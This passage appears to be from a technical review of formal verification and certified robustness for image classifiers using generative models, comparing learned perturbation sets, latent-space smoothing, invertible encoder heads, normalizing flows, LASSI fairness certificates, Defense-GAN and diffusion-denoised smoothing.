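Their main comparison gives approximation errors of 0.11, 0.005 and 0.006. These are larger than the reconstruction errors because the two measures use different codes. For the reconstruction error, the encoder takes the real variation as input and returns a distribution, and the code is drawn at random from that distribution with no limit on the code's size. For the approximation error, the code has to stay in the ball. The search for this code starts from the encoder's mean code, moves it into the ball if necessary, and takes 50 gradient steps.

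Wong and Kolter don't explain the gap, and the limit on the code probably doesn't account for all of it. The longest mean code they report for CIFAR-10 has length 26.6, which is inside the ball. The random draws lie further out, but many of them should also be inside. For an average pair of digits, the mean squared length of a draw is at most about 128 + 44 = 172 if the encoder's spread is no wider than the prior network's. This corresponds to a length of about 13, inside the radius of 14. The ball would then contain codes with errors near 0.04, although the search stopped at 0.11. Much of the approximation error could therefore be search error, and on CIFAR-10 the gradient steps even made the average slightly worse.

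Even the smaller errors are large for a certificate. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. At that distance, the methods that Sun and colleagues compare certify hardly any CIFAR-10 images. If the images were first rescaled to unit variance, a common step in training, the same error would be a distance of about 1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

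The generator also doesn't necessarily reproduce the original image. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the target image in each training pair was always corrupted, so training did not require S(x) to contain x. When Wong and Kolter used random pairs that included the originals as targets, the radius grew from 28 to 34, and the approximation error after the search rose from 0.006 to 0.010.

### Smoothing over latent codes

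To get guarantees over these sets, Wong and Kolter use randomised smoothing with the noise added to the latent code instead of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, their strongest noise level certified 39.4 percent of test images at a radius of 3.9, the median code length for real corruptions, and none at 10.2, the 75th percentile. A certificate at the median radius covers blur but not fog, frost or snow, which lie outside even a ball of radius 5. That larger ball contains the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression.

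Smoothing has a further problem when the input already contains the real variation. The certificate covers a vote over the images G(x, z + noise), all made from the clear photograph x. A deployed system that receives the foggy photograph x̃ would vote over G(x̃, noise), varying an image that is already foggy. The two votes are the same only if successive changes add up in the latent code. With the simple fog formula they don't, because applying z = 0.5 twice leaves a quarter of the contrast, which corresponds to z = 0.75 rather than the 1 that addition would give.

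*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also applies Gaussian smoothing in a generator's latent space. It defines its classifiers on generated images, so how to extend the method to photographs remains an open question.

### Verifying the classifier itself

Wu and colleagues avoid the vote by verifying the original classifier on every image in a learned set. For each kind of change, they train a separate conditional variational autoencoder with eight latent variables and connect its generator to the classifier. The photograph is fixed during the proof, so only the eight latent variables vary.

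The main difficulty is the sigmoid, the curved function that the generator's last layer applies to each of its 784 or 3,072 outputs. Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines and run a verifier. If it finds a counterexample, they accept it as real only if its values lie on the actual curves. Otherwise, they add a bound made of two line segments that excludes it and run the verifier again. They add bounds gradually because bounding every curve tightly from the start made the proofs too slow. The limit is 30 new bounds in the first round and doubles each round.

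The table shows how many images they certified within 20 minutes each, out of 100 that the classifier labels correctly.

| Change | Latent radius 0.1 | Latent radius 0.2 | Latent radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

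These radii are small compared with the variation the generator is supposed to represent. Even if the limit of 0.5 applies to each of the eight numbers separately, only about one in 2,200 codes drawn from the prior network's distribution falls within it. Codes for real variations may lie even further out, because training gave the divergence penalty a weight of only 0.01. Wu and colleagues report no approximation error for their generators, so nobody can tell from these results how many real foggy or rotated images lie close to the certified sets.

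Some of these generators may also lose detail from the original image. The smaller digit generator passes the 784 pixels and eight latent numbers through a layer of 200 units, so it compresses the image. The corresponding layer in the CIFAR-10 generators has 4,096 values, more than the image has.

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of training the classifier, using sheared digits and a latent radius of 0.1. They certified 62 percent of 500 images with ordinary training and 87 percent with training on learned variations. Two other training methods gave nearly equal accuracy on generated images, 78.7 and 79.5 percent, but their certified rates were 37 and 74 percent, a difference that testing on generated images alone would have missed.

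Verification has since become much easier for networks of this size. Ladner and colleagues include 72 problems with sheared digits in the 2026 competition, and six tools solved all of them, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. For such networks, the generator is now a bigger limitation than the verifier.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the guarantee depends on the quality of the network in the specification, and that the conditions of Wong and Kolter's theorem may not hold in practice. They suggest checking the learned changes as part of verification. But they overstate the theorem when they say that a close match exists for any real pair if the loss over the whole population is small enough. Wong and Kolter prove this only for pairs that individually meet the conditions. Wu's co-author Alexander Robey repeats the warning and the overstatement in his thesis, *Algorithms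 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

Diffusion models can also take an image as input (*Improving Image-to-Image Translation via a Rectified Flow Reformulation*, 2026) and might produce more realistic variations. But a verifier would have to follow the code through every denoising step, and latent diffusion models would bring back the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

### The cost of paired images

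Wong and Kolter's method needs pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the change. A program can make these for blur or rotation, but for real changes someone has to photograph the scene again. Their lighting data contain about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. Wu and colleagues mention the cost of photographing the same street at different times of day, but think safety-critical uses may justify it. One variation per image can be enough, at least in a simple case. On the digits, a generator trained with one variation per image had an approximation error of 0.10, about the same as one given new variations throughout training.

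The two images should also differ only in the intended change. If a bicycle is in the clear image but not in the foggy one, the generator may learn to remove bicycles when it adds fog. Wong and Kolter mention a method by Robey and colleagues that learns changes from separate datasets without matching the images. This makes data easier to collect, but measuring the approximation error for a given photograph requires a real variation of it. Where pairs are available, the conformal method for residuals also works for approximation errors.

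A learned set covers only the kinds of change in its training pairs. With the strongest smoothing noise, Wong and Kolter's classifier was 84.7 percent accurate on the 12 corruptions in the training data but 65.0 percent accurate on three others. A certificate for fog does not cover a dirty lens, and separate certificates for fog and darkness do not cover the two together.

The certificate is also specific to one original photograph. To test whether it covers a new foggy image, the user needs a clear photograph of the same scene from the same position. A fixed camera above a junction could have one on file, but a car on an unfamiliar road would not.

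## Certificates on the encoder's output, invertible models, and classifying the reconstruction

An image-conditioned generator needs a photograph of the scene before the change. Other designs handle the mismatch between a photograph and its reconstruction differently. The verifier can start from an encoder's output and skip the generated image, the generator can be a network with an exact inverse, or the deployed system can classify the reconstruction instead of the photograph. Each design removes the mismatch from the argument, but some error remains in another form.

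### Attaching an encoder to the network's own features

Hanspal and Lomuscio designed their method in response to problems with pipelines like ApproxLine, which join an encoder, a decoder and the network under study. The set of certified codes, C, can include codes of unrelated images and leave out codes of images relevant to the user. The verifier also checks the network only on reconstructions. If the decoder never draws eyeglasses, the proof may seem to show that eyeglasses do not affect the network, even though it covered no images with eyeglasses. The proof also takes a lot of computation because the verifier must follow every code through the decoder as well as the network.

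Their method splits the network f in two. The early layers F turn an image into a list of features, and the remaining layers H turn the features into an answer, so f(x) = H(F(x)). They then attach an encoding head e, which turns the features into a latent code. The head is invertible, so each code corresponds to exactly one list of features. The encoder for the whole image is E(x) = e(F(x)), and the verifier proves that

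H(e⁻¹(z)) ∈ Y for every z ∈ C

Suppose the code E(x) of a photograph x is in C. Applying e⁻¹ to the code gives back F(x), so H(e⁻¹(E(x))) = H(F(x)) = f(x), and the certificate covers the network's answer on the photograph itself. The argument uses no generated image, so there is no residual. One forward pass is enough to compute the code and check whether it is in C. The method uses a decoder only to help train the latent space and to turn counterexamples into pictures.

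The two-pixel classifier with the score 1 + x₁ − x₂ shows the difference. Let F compute the single feature u = x₁ − x₂, let H(u) = 1 + u, and let the head be z = 2u. If C runs from −1.6 to 0, then u is at least −0.8 and the score is at least 0.2. Image a, (0.2, 0.9), has the code −1.4, so the certificate covers it. Image b, (−0.3, 1.0), which the classifier gets wrong, has the code −2.6, outside C. With the generator G(z) = (z, 2z), both images had codes in the certified region, so being in the region did not distinguish the correctly classified image from the misclassified one.

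The check is reliable because the code preserves everything that H uses. This also means that anyone who has computed F(x) can just run H, so the check adds little for a photograph they already have.

### Results on portraits

Hanspal and Lomuscio compared their method with decoder pipelines on 64 by 64 pixel portraits from CelebA, using a network that classifies people as male or female. In each of the 100 problems, the verifier must prove that the classification stays the same along the straight segment between the codes of a portrait and its mirror image. The table gives the outcomes, the average time for a successful proof, and the root-mean-square reconstruction error per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1.

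| Pipeline | Activations in the proof | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Seconds per proof | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 | 0.064 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 | 0.053 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none | 0.051 |
| Invertible head, 32 features | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.058 |
| Invertible head, 64 features | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
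| Invertible head, 192 features | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.035 |
| Invertible head, 392 features | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.031 |

The decoder with the lowest error of the three was too large for the verifier to prove anything. With the invertible head, the decoder can be any size because the proof doesn't cover it. On 128 by 128 portraits, the reconstruction error of three such pipelines ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, yet the verifier proved 95 or 96 problems with each.

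However, the proof counts measure different properties. A decoder pipeline tests the network on generated portraits, whereas the invertible head tests only the last layers on lists of features. Some counterexamples the decoder pipelines find may come from blurred portraits, but others may be real weaknesses that the feature segment misses.

A segment between two lists of features can also be too easy to certify. If e and H were both linear, the margin at any point on the segment would be a weighted average of the margins at its ends, so the proof would succeed whenever the network classified both photographs correctly and would give no information about heads at intermediate angles. The pipeline with 32 features comes closest to this case, since its proof involves only 64 activations, and it has the highest success rate. Splitting the network earlier includes more of its layers in the proof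 and gives a more demanding test.

The method extended to larger networks. With ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers for portraits, traffic signs and 3D objects, the verifier proved 92 to 96 of 100 segment problems, in under five seconds each on average. Regions in which every entry of the code varies were much harder to verify. With 32 features, Hanspal and Lomuscio could certify changes of at most 0.01 per entry, and for fewer than 10 percent of the images they tried.

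### Whether real variations have codes in C

The ends of each segment are the codes of real photographs, so the certificate covers at least those two photographs. It covers a photograph of the head at an intermediate angle only if that photograph's code is on the segment. Hanspal and Lomuscio say they do not solve this problem, but they propose a way to measure it.

For traffic signs, clothing and 3D objects, a program can produce the intermediate images, for instance by rotating an object in small steps. The test has four steps:

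1. Encode the two images at the extremes of the change and join their codes by a path.
2. Encode the images in between.
3. Measure the distance from each of these codes to the path.
4. Divide by the square root of the number of entries, so that codes of different lengths are comparable.

For most problems, the distances were low compared with those in an untrained latent space. They fell further when the encoder and decoder were trained to invert each other, or when the path could curve to stay among realistic images.

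Even when the distance is low, the codes of the real variations lie beside the path and outside the certificate. Widening the path to include nearby codes would cover them, and because codes have 32 to 1,024 entries, this adds far fewer inputs than widening a set of images. But the certified regions around single images reached only 0.01 per entry. The marks on the chart of distances, at 0.3, 1, 2 and 3, are too coarse to show whether any distances are that small. Hanspal and Lomuscio also report no distances for the turning heads. Measuring those would require photographs of the same head at intermediate angles.

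The user also has to know what the codes in C represent, which requires decoding them, so reconstruction error still affects the interpretation of the result, but only the interpretation. When the verifier found a code that broke the property, Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded it and ran the whole network on the picture. The network also misclassified the picture in 34 percent of cases for portraits, 85 percent for traffic signs and 70 percent for clothing. A short gradient search starting from each failed code raised these figures to 100, 92 and 96 percent. For portraits, the search took a median of 2.75 steps, compared with 174 from an ordinary code, so the verifier's counterexamples were usually close to real failures even when the network classified their decoded pictures correctly.

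A successful proof can't be followed up in this way. The pictures decoded from a certified region may show a head turning smoothly, but encoding them again may give codes outside C. *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction* (2025) notes a similar gap in the verification of control systems, where latent-space techniques often work well in practice but typically lack guarantees of correctness.

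Another possible objection is that the network under study helps to define its own test. If F ignores pedestrians, a street has the same code with or without a pedestrian, and the certificate covers both cases. Hanspal and Lomuscio count this as an advantage, because it proves that the network's output is stable under the change. They are right about changes that should not affect the output, such as a turning head. But a pedestrian should affect it, so here the stability is a defect, and the user would need a specification that requires different outputs with and without the pedestrian.

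### Generators with an exact inverse

A normalizing flow is a generator that takes as many latent numbers as the image has colour values and can be run backwards. It consists of many simple steps. An additive coupling step divides its input into two groups, keeps the first group, and adds to the second group an amount that a network m computes from the first:

y₁ = z₁
y₂ = z₂ + m(z₁)

Because the first group is unchanged, the inverse can compute the same amount and subtract it:

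z₁ = y₁
z₂ = y₂ − m(y₁)

This works even if m itself has no inverse. Later steps use different groups, so every number eventually changes. In exact arithmetic, each photograph has exactly one code, the inverse computes it without a search, and the residual is zero.

With m(z₁) = 2z₁, a single step generates the two-pixel images (z₁, z₂ + 2z₁). Setting z₂ to zero gives the earlier generator, (z, 2z). Image a now has the code (0.2, 0.5) and image b has the code (−0.3, 1.6), and both reconstructions are perfect. The second entry of each code is now the part of the image that the old generator could not produce.

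The old certified region, with z₁ from 0 to 0.5 and z₂ equal to zero, contains neither code. A useful region must also let z₂ vary. The score on generated images is 1 − z₁ − z₂, so a box with z₁ from 0 to 0.25 and z₂ from −0.6 to 0.6 has a minimum score of 0.15 and includes image a. No region with a valid proof can include image b, because the classifier misclassifies it.

A flow therefore replaces the problem of a large residual with that of a code outside C. The code for a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 entries, and sensor noise alone will usually change nearly all of them. A region that allows for these changes has as many free inputs as a ball of pixel changes, so it is likely to be just as hard to verify.

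### When the exact inverse fails on a computer

Computers round every number, and a flow's inverse can magnify the rounding errors. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, bound the damage. Let T be the map from image to code, δ the rounding error in the code, and δ′ the rounding error of the inverse pass. The distance between the image and its reconstruction is then at most

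K ‖δ‖ + ‖δ′‖

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. For additive steps, K has a fixed limit if m has a Lipschitz constant. Many flows use affine steps instead, which also multiply the second group by a factor that depends on the first. If that factor gets close to zero, the inverse has to divide by it, and K has no limit that holds for all images.

In one of their examples, each step multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight steps, a starting value of 1 contributes only 0.00000001 to the result. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent such a small difference in a result of this size, so the starting value is lost, even though the formula for the inverse is correct.

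The same failure occurs in trained models. Behrmann and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from several datasets using a version of Glow, a flow model, trained on CIFAR-10. They used 10,000 images from each of the other datasets. They repeated the test with a Residual Flow, a design that limits how much each step can stretch or shrink distances.

| Images | Glow: share with infinite error | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
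|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform random noise | 100% | none | 0.017 |

Glow reconstructed images like those it was trained on almost perfectly, but often failed on ordinary photographs from other sources. The Residual Flow never failed completely, although its typical error on CIFAR-10 was several hundred times larger than Glow's. Behrmann and colleagues also searched among images that differ from a training image by less than one brightness step and found some that a flow reconstructed badly, so good average results on familiar images do not guarantee that every such image will be reconstructed well.

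Users can easily detect these failures by decoding each code and comparing the result with the photograph. When the inverse works, the remaining error is usually small enough to stay within the classifier's margin. More stable designs, such as those that keep the scaling factors between 0.5 and 1, can prevent the failures but restrict what the flow can represent. *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026) limits both stretching and shrinking in an invertible network that rearranges an autoencoder's latent space. Such a network adds almost no error, but the autoencoder's residual remains.

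### Choosing a region by probability

A flow can also assign a probability density to each image, which GANs do not do and variational autoencoders do only approximately. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use this density to choose C. They build the flow from additive and linear steps, which change volumes by the same factor everywhere. The most probable images then correspond to the most probable codes, and with a suitable latent distribution those codes form a ball around zero. The user sets the radius so that the ball, which serves as C, contains a chosen share q of the model's distribution. If real images followed the same distribution, a share q of them would have codes in C.

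This directly answers the question of coverage, but the answer depends on how well the flow matches real data, and the regions in the experiments were small. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each handwritten digit, using 10-by-10-pixel images, and set q to 1 percent. This means that even among digits drawn from the flow itself, 99 percent would have codes outside the region. Their timing experiments covered only part of the remaining 1 percent, because the ball's shape did not suit one of the two verifiers.

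Raising q greatly increases the ball's volume. If the 100 latent entries follow a standard Laplace distribution, the ball needs a radius of about 78 to contain 1 percent of codes and about 125 to contain 99 percent. In 100 dimensions, this 60 percent increase in radius multiplies the volume by more than 10²⁰. The choice of verifier matters a great deal as the region grows. In one test, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN had certified in 20 milliseconds.

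The flow made the counterexamples more informative. Abu Zaid and colleagues looked for digits that a classifier recognised with low confidence. Searching all possible images returned noise, while searching only within the flow's region returned images that resembled a 7 and an 8.

### LASSI and similar people

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, built a certificate for larger images on Glow. Their system, LASSI, certifies that a classifier gives the same answer to people who differ only in a chosen attribute, such as skin tone. For a photograph x, the set of similar people is a segment of codes:

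S(x) = { E(x) + t a : |t| ≤ ε }

The direction a is the average code of portraits with the attribute minus the average code of portraits without it. The deployed system encodes the photograph with Glow, turns the code into a shorter representation, and classifies that. One smoothing procedure proves that the representations of all codes in S(x) lie within some distance of a centre. Another proves that the classifier's answer stays the same within a second distance of that centre. If the second distance is larger than the first, every code in S(x) gets the same answer, with a stated confidence of 98.9 percent.

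The theorem assumes that Glow is exactly invertible. The original photograph would be safe even without this assumption, because the deployed system starts from E(x), the midpoint of the segment. The assumption matters for the changed images, because the system re-encodes the image generated from a code z′, and the certificate applies only if the result is z′.

LASSI certified 98.0 percent of 312 CelebA portraits when the task was smile detection and the attribute was skin tone. A version without the fairness training certified only 0.6 percent, though its accuracy was almost the same (86.3 percent, compared with 85.9 for LASSI). When skin tone, age and hair colour could all vary, LASSI certified 86.5 percent and the other version certified none. But working from Glow's codes reduces accuracy. An ordinary network reached 87.2 percent on the codes, while a ResNet-18 reached 90.9 percent on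 the portraits themselves.

A second photograph of the same person in slightly different light also has an exact code, but that code will almost certainly lie outside a one-dimensional segment in a 12,288-dimensional space. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that images a person would call similar can lie outside the set, and that certificates may not always transfer to the real world.

CelebA has no pairs of photographs that differ only in skin tone, so the LASSI paper tested the transfer on computer-generated 3D shapes. Each shape has 15 versions that differ only in orientation, and the task was to name its colour. LASSI certified 81.3 percent of 300 test shapes. The classifier's answer changed with orientation for only one shape (0.3 percent), and no version of that shape had a certificate. This is encouraging, but one failure is too few to show how well the certificates separate consistent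 cases from inconsistent ones. Images of simple shapes are also much easier to model than faces.

### Letting the network see only reconstructions

An engineer can make the deployed system match the proof by replacing f(x) with

h(x) = f(G(E(x)))

If E(x) is in C, the latent-space certificate applies to h(x) exactly, regardless of how good the encoder is, how large the residual is, or whether someone has tampered with the photograph. With this approach, Parameshwaran and Wang would not need to assume that their steering controller's output changes by at most about one percent when a reconstruction replaces the photograph. The change would still affect how well the car steers, but the proof would apply whatever its size.

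Le and colleagues, whose communication systems already work on reconstructions, also include the encoder in the proof and start from changes to the original input. To keep the problem small, they describe changes such as blurring and sharpening by a single strength between 0 and 1. The verifier accounts for how each change moves the code, so the user does not have to assume that the codes stay in a given region.

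The error now affects the network's input. In the two-pixel example, images a, b and c all have codes in the certified region, so h puts all three in class A. This corrects the classifier's mistake on image b. But if b had really belonged to the class the original classifier gave it, h would have replaced a correct answer with a certified wrong one. A generator that leaves pedestrians out of its reconstructions of street images causes the same kind of error.

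An engineer could make the certificate apply to every possible photograph by moving any code outside C to the nearest point inside it. The output of h would then always be allowed, even for a photograph of a wall. This guarantee might be useful for a controller that must never steer beyond a certain angle, but it would be worthless for a system that reports whether the road is clear.

### Defense-GAN and its weaknesses

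Researchers first used this design to remove deliberate tampering. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a GAN on unaltered images and places it in front of a classifier. For each incoming image, the system uses gradient descent with restarts to search for the code whose output is closest to the image, then classifies that reconstruction. The researchers expected the reconstruction to leave out the attacker's changes because the GAN had learned only from unaltered images.

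With 200 steps and 10 starting codes, Defense-GAN raised one classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits under a simple attack from 21.7 to 98.8 percent, close to the 99.7 percent the classifier reached without the attack. On pictures of clothing, Defense-GAN raised the accuracy under attack from 10.2 to 87.9 percent.

These figures come from attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier and the defence, and other results in the same paper make them look less reliable. When the attacker knew neither and prepared the images on a substitute network, the same classifier with Defense-GAN was less accurate, at only 48 to 59 percent on clothing. Full knowledge should never make an attacker weaker, since that attacker could also use a substitute network. The lower accuracy suggests that the full-knowledge attacks missed harmful changes. Samangouei and colleagues argue that their search loop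 makes gradients hard to compute, but this only makes an attack harder to find and doesn't rule it out.

Running the search for more steps improved accuracy on unaltered images, but accuracy on attacked images eventually fell because the reconstruction began to include the attacker's changes. The reconstruction with the smallest residual is therefore not always the best choice when an image may have been altered. Samangouei and colleagues also used the residual to detect attacks, which worked well for large changes but less well for small ones.

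*Generative Models for Security*, a 2021 survey, points out that an attacker can use a generative model too. Such an image may fool the classifier without containing any added pattern for the defence to remove. Here, the attacker finds a code z for which f misclassifies G(z). A latent-space certificate rules out these images for every code in C. It would not stop an attacker from altering a photograph so that its code moves to a part of the latent space where a different answer is correct for the generated image.

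### Denoising with a certificate

Current systems with certificates usually remove noise instead of searching for a latent code. Denoised smoothing is randomised smoothing in which a denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the input before the classifier processes it. The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, so it holds even if the denoiser works badly. Sun and colleagues build their classifiers this way, with diffusion models as denoisers.

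*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Ali Hedayatnia and colleagues, shows what happens to the reconstruction error. If σ is the strength of the noise, n the noise actually added (scaled to strength 1) and n̂ the denoiser's estimate of it, the cleaned image is

x + σ (n − n̂)

The classifier therefore receives the photograph plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the cleaned image grew steadily with σ. Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images the classifier receives less accurate.

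Hedayatnia and colleagues reduced the damage by training the classifier on cleaned images, especially ones whose noise they adjusted to cause mistakes. The table shows, for each radius, the share of 100 ImageNet photographs for which the answer is correct and certified.

| Classifier | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary images | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Also trained on cleaned images | 59% | 39% | 22% |
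| Also trained on difficult cleaned images | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The same remedy should help any system that classifies reconstructions, as long as the reconstructions keep the information the classifier needs. If the generator removes a pedestrian, for example, no amount of training will enable the classifier to detect that pedestrian.

Some purification methods also steer the denoiser towards a better image as it runs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that such adaptive methods are hard to analyse rigorously, and proposes a version with a guarantee that holds across many guided steps. These certificates apply to real photographs without inversion, but they cover only small pixel changes, not visible ones such as fog or a turning head.

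### How the designs compare

The table lists what each design requires for a new photograph. None of the three provides a guarantee for a photograph whose code is outside C.

| Design | What the verifier proves | What the system checks | What the user still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder on the network's features | The last layers give an allowed output for every code in C | The code is in C | The codes in C represent the intended changes |
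| Normalizing flow | f gives an allowed output on every image generated from C | The code is in C and the inverse has worked | C is large enough to include real variations |
| Classifying the reconstruction | f gives an allowed output on every image generated from C | The code is in C | The reconstruction keeps everything that matters for the answer |

The choice depends partly on what the engineer can change. A flow leaves the deployed network as it is, but it is the hardest to verify because its codes are as long as the images. With the invertible head, the proof takes much less computation, although Hanspal and Lomuscio note that the original network may need training together with the head. Classifying the reconstruction works with any generator that a verifier can handle, but it changes the deployed system and adds encoding and decoding time to every decision.

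A residual test can still be useful in the designs whose proofs do not need one. With an invertible head, the system can decode the latent code and compare the decoded image with the photograph, and with h it already has the reconstruction. A large residual would not invalidate the certificate in either case, but it could alert the operator that the photograph shows something the generator has not learned to produce.
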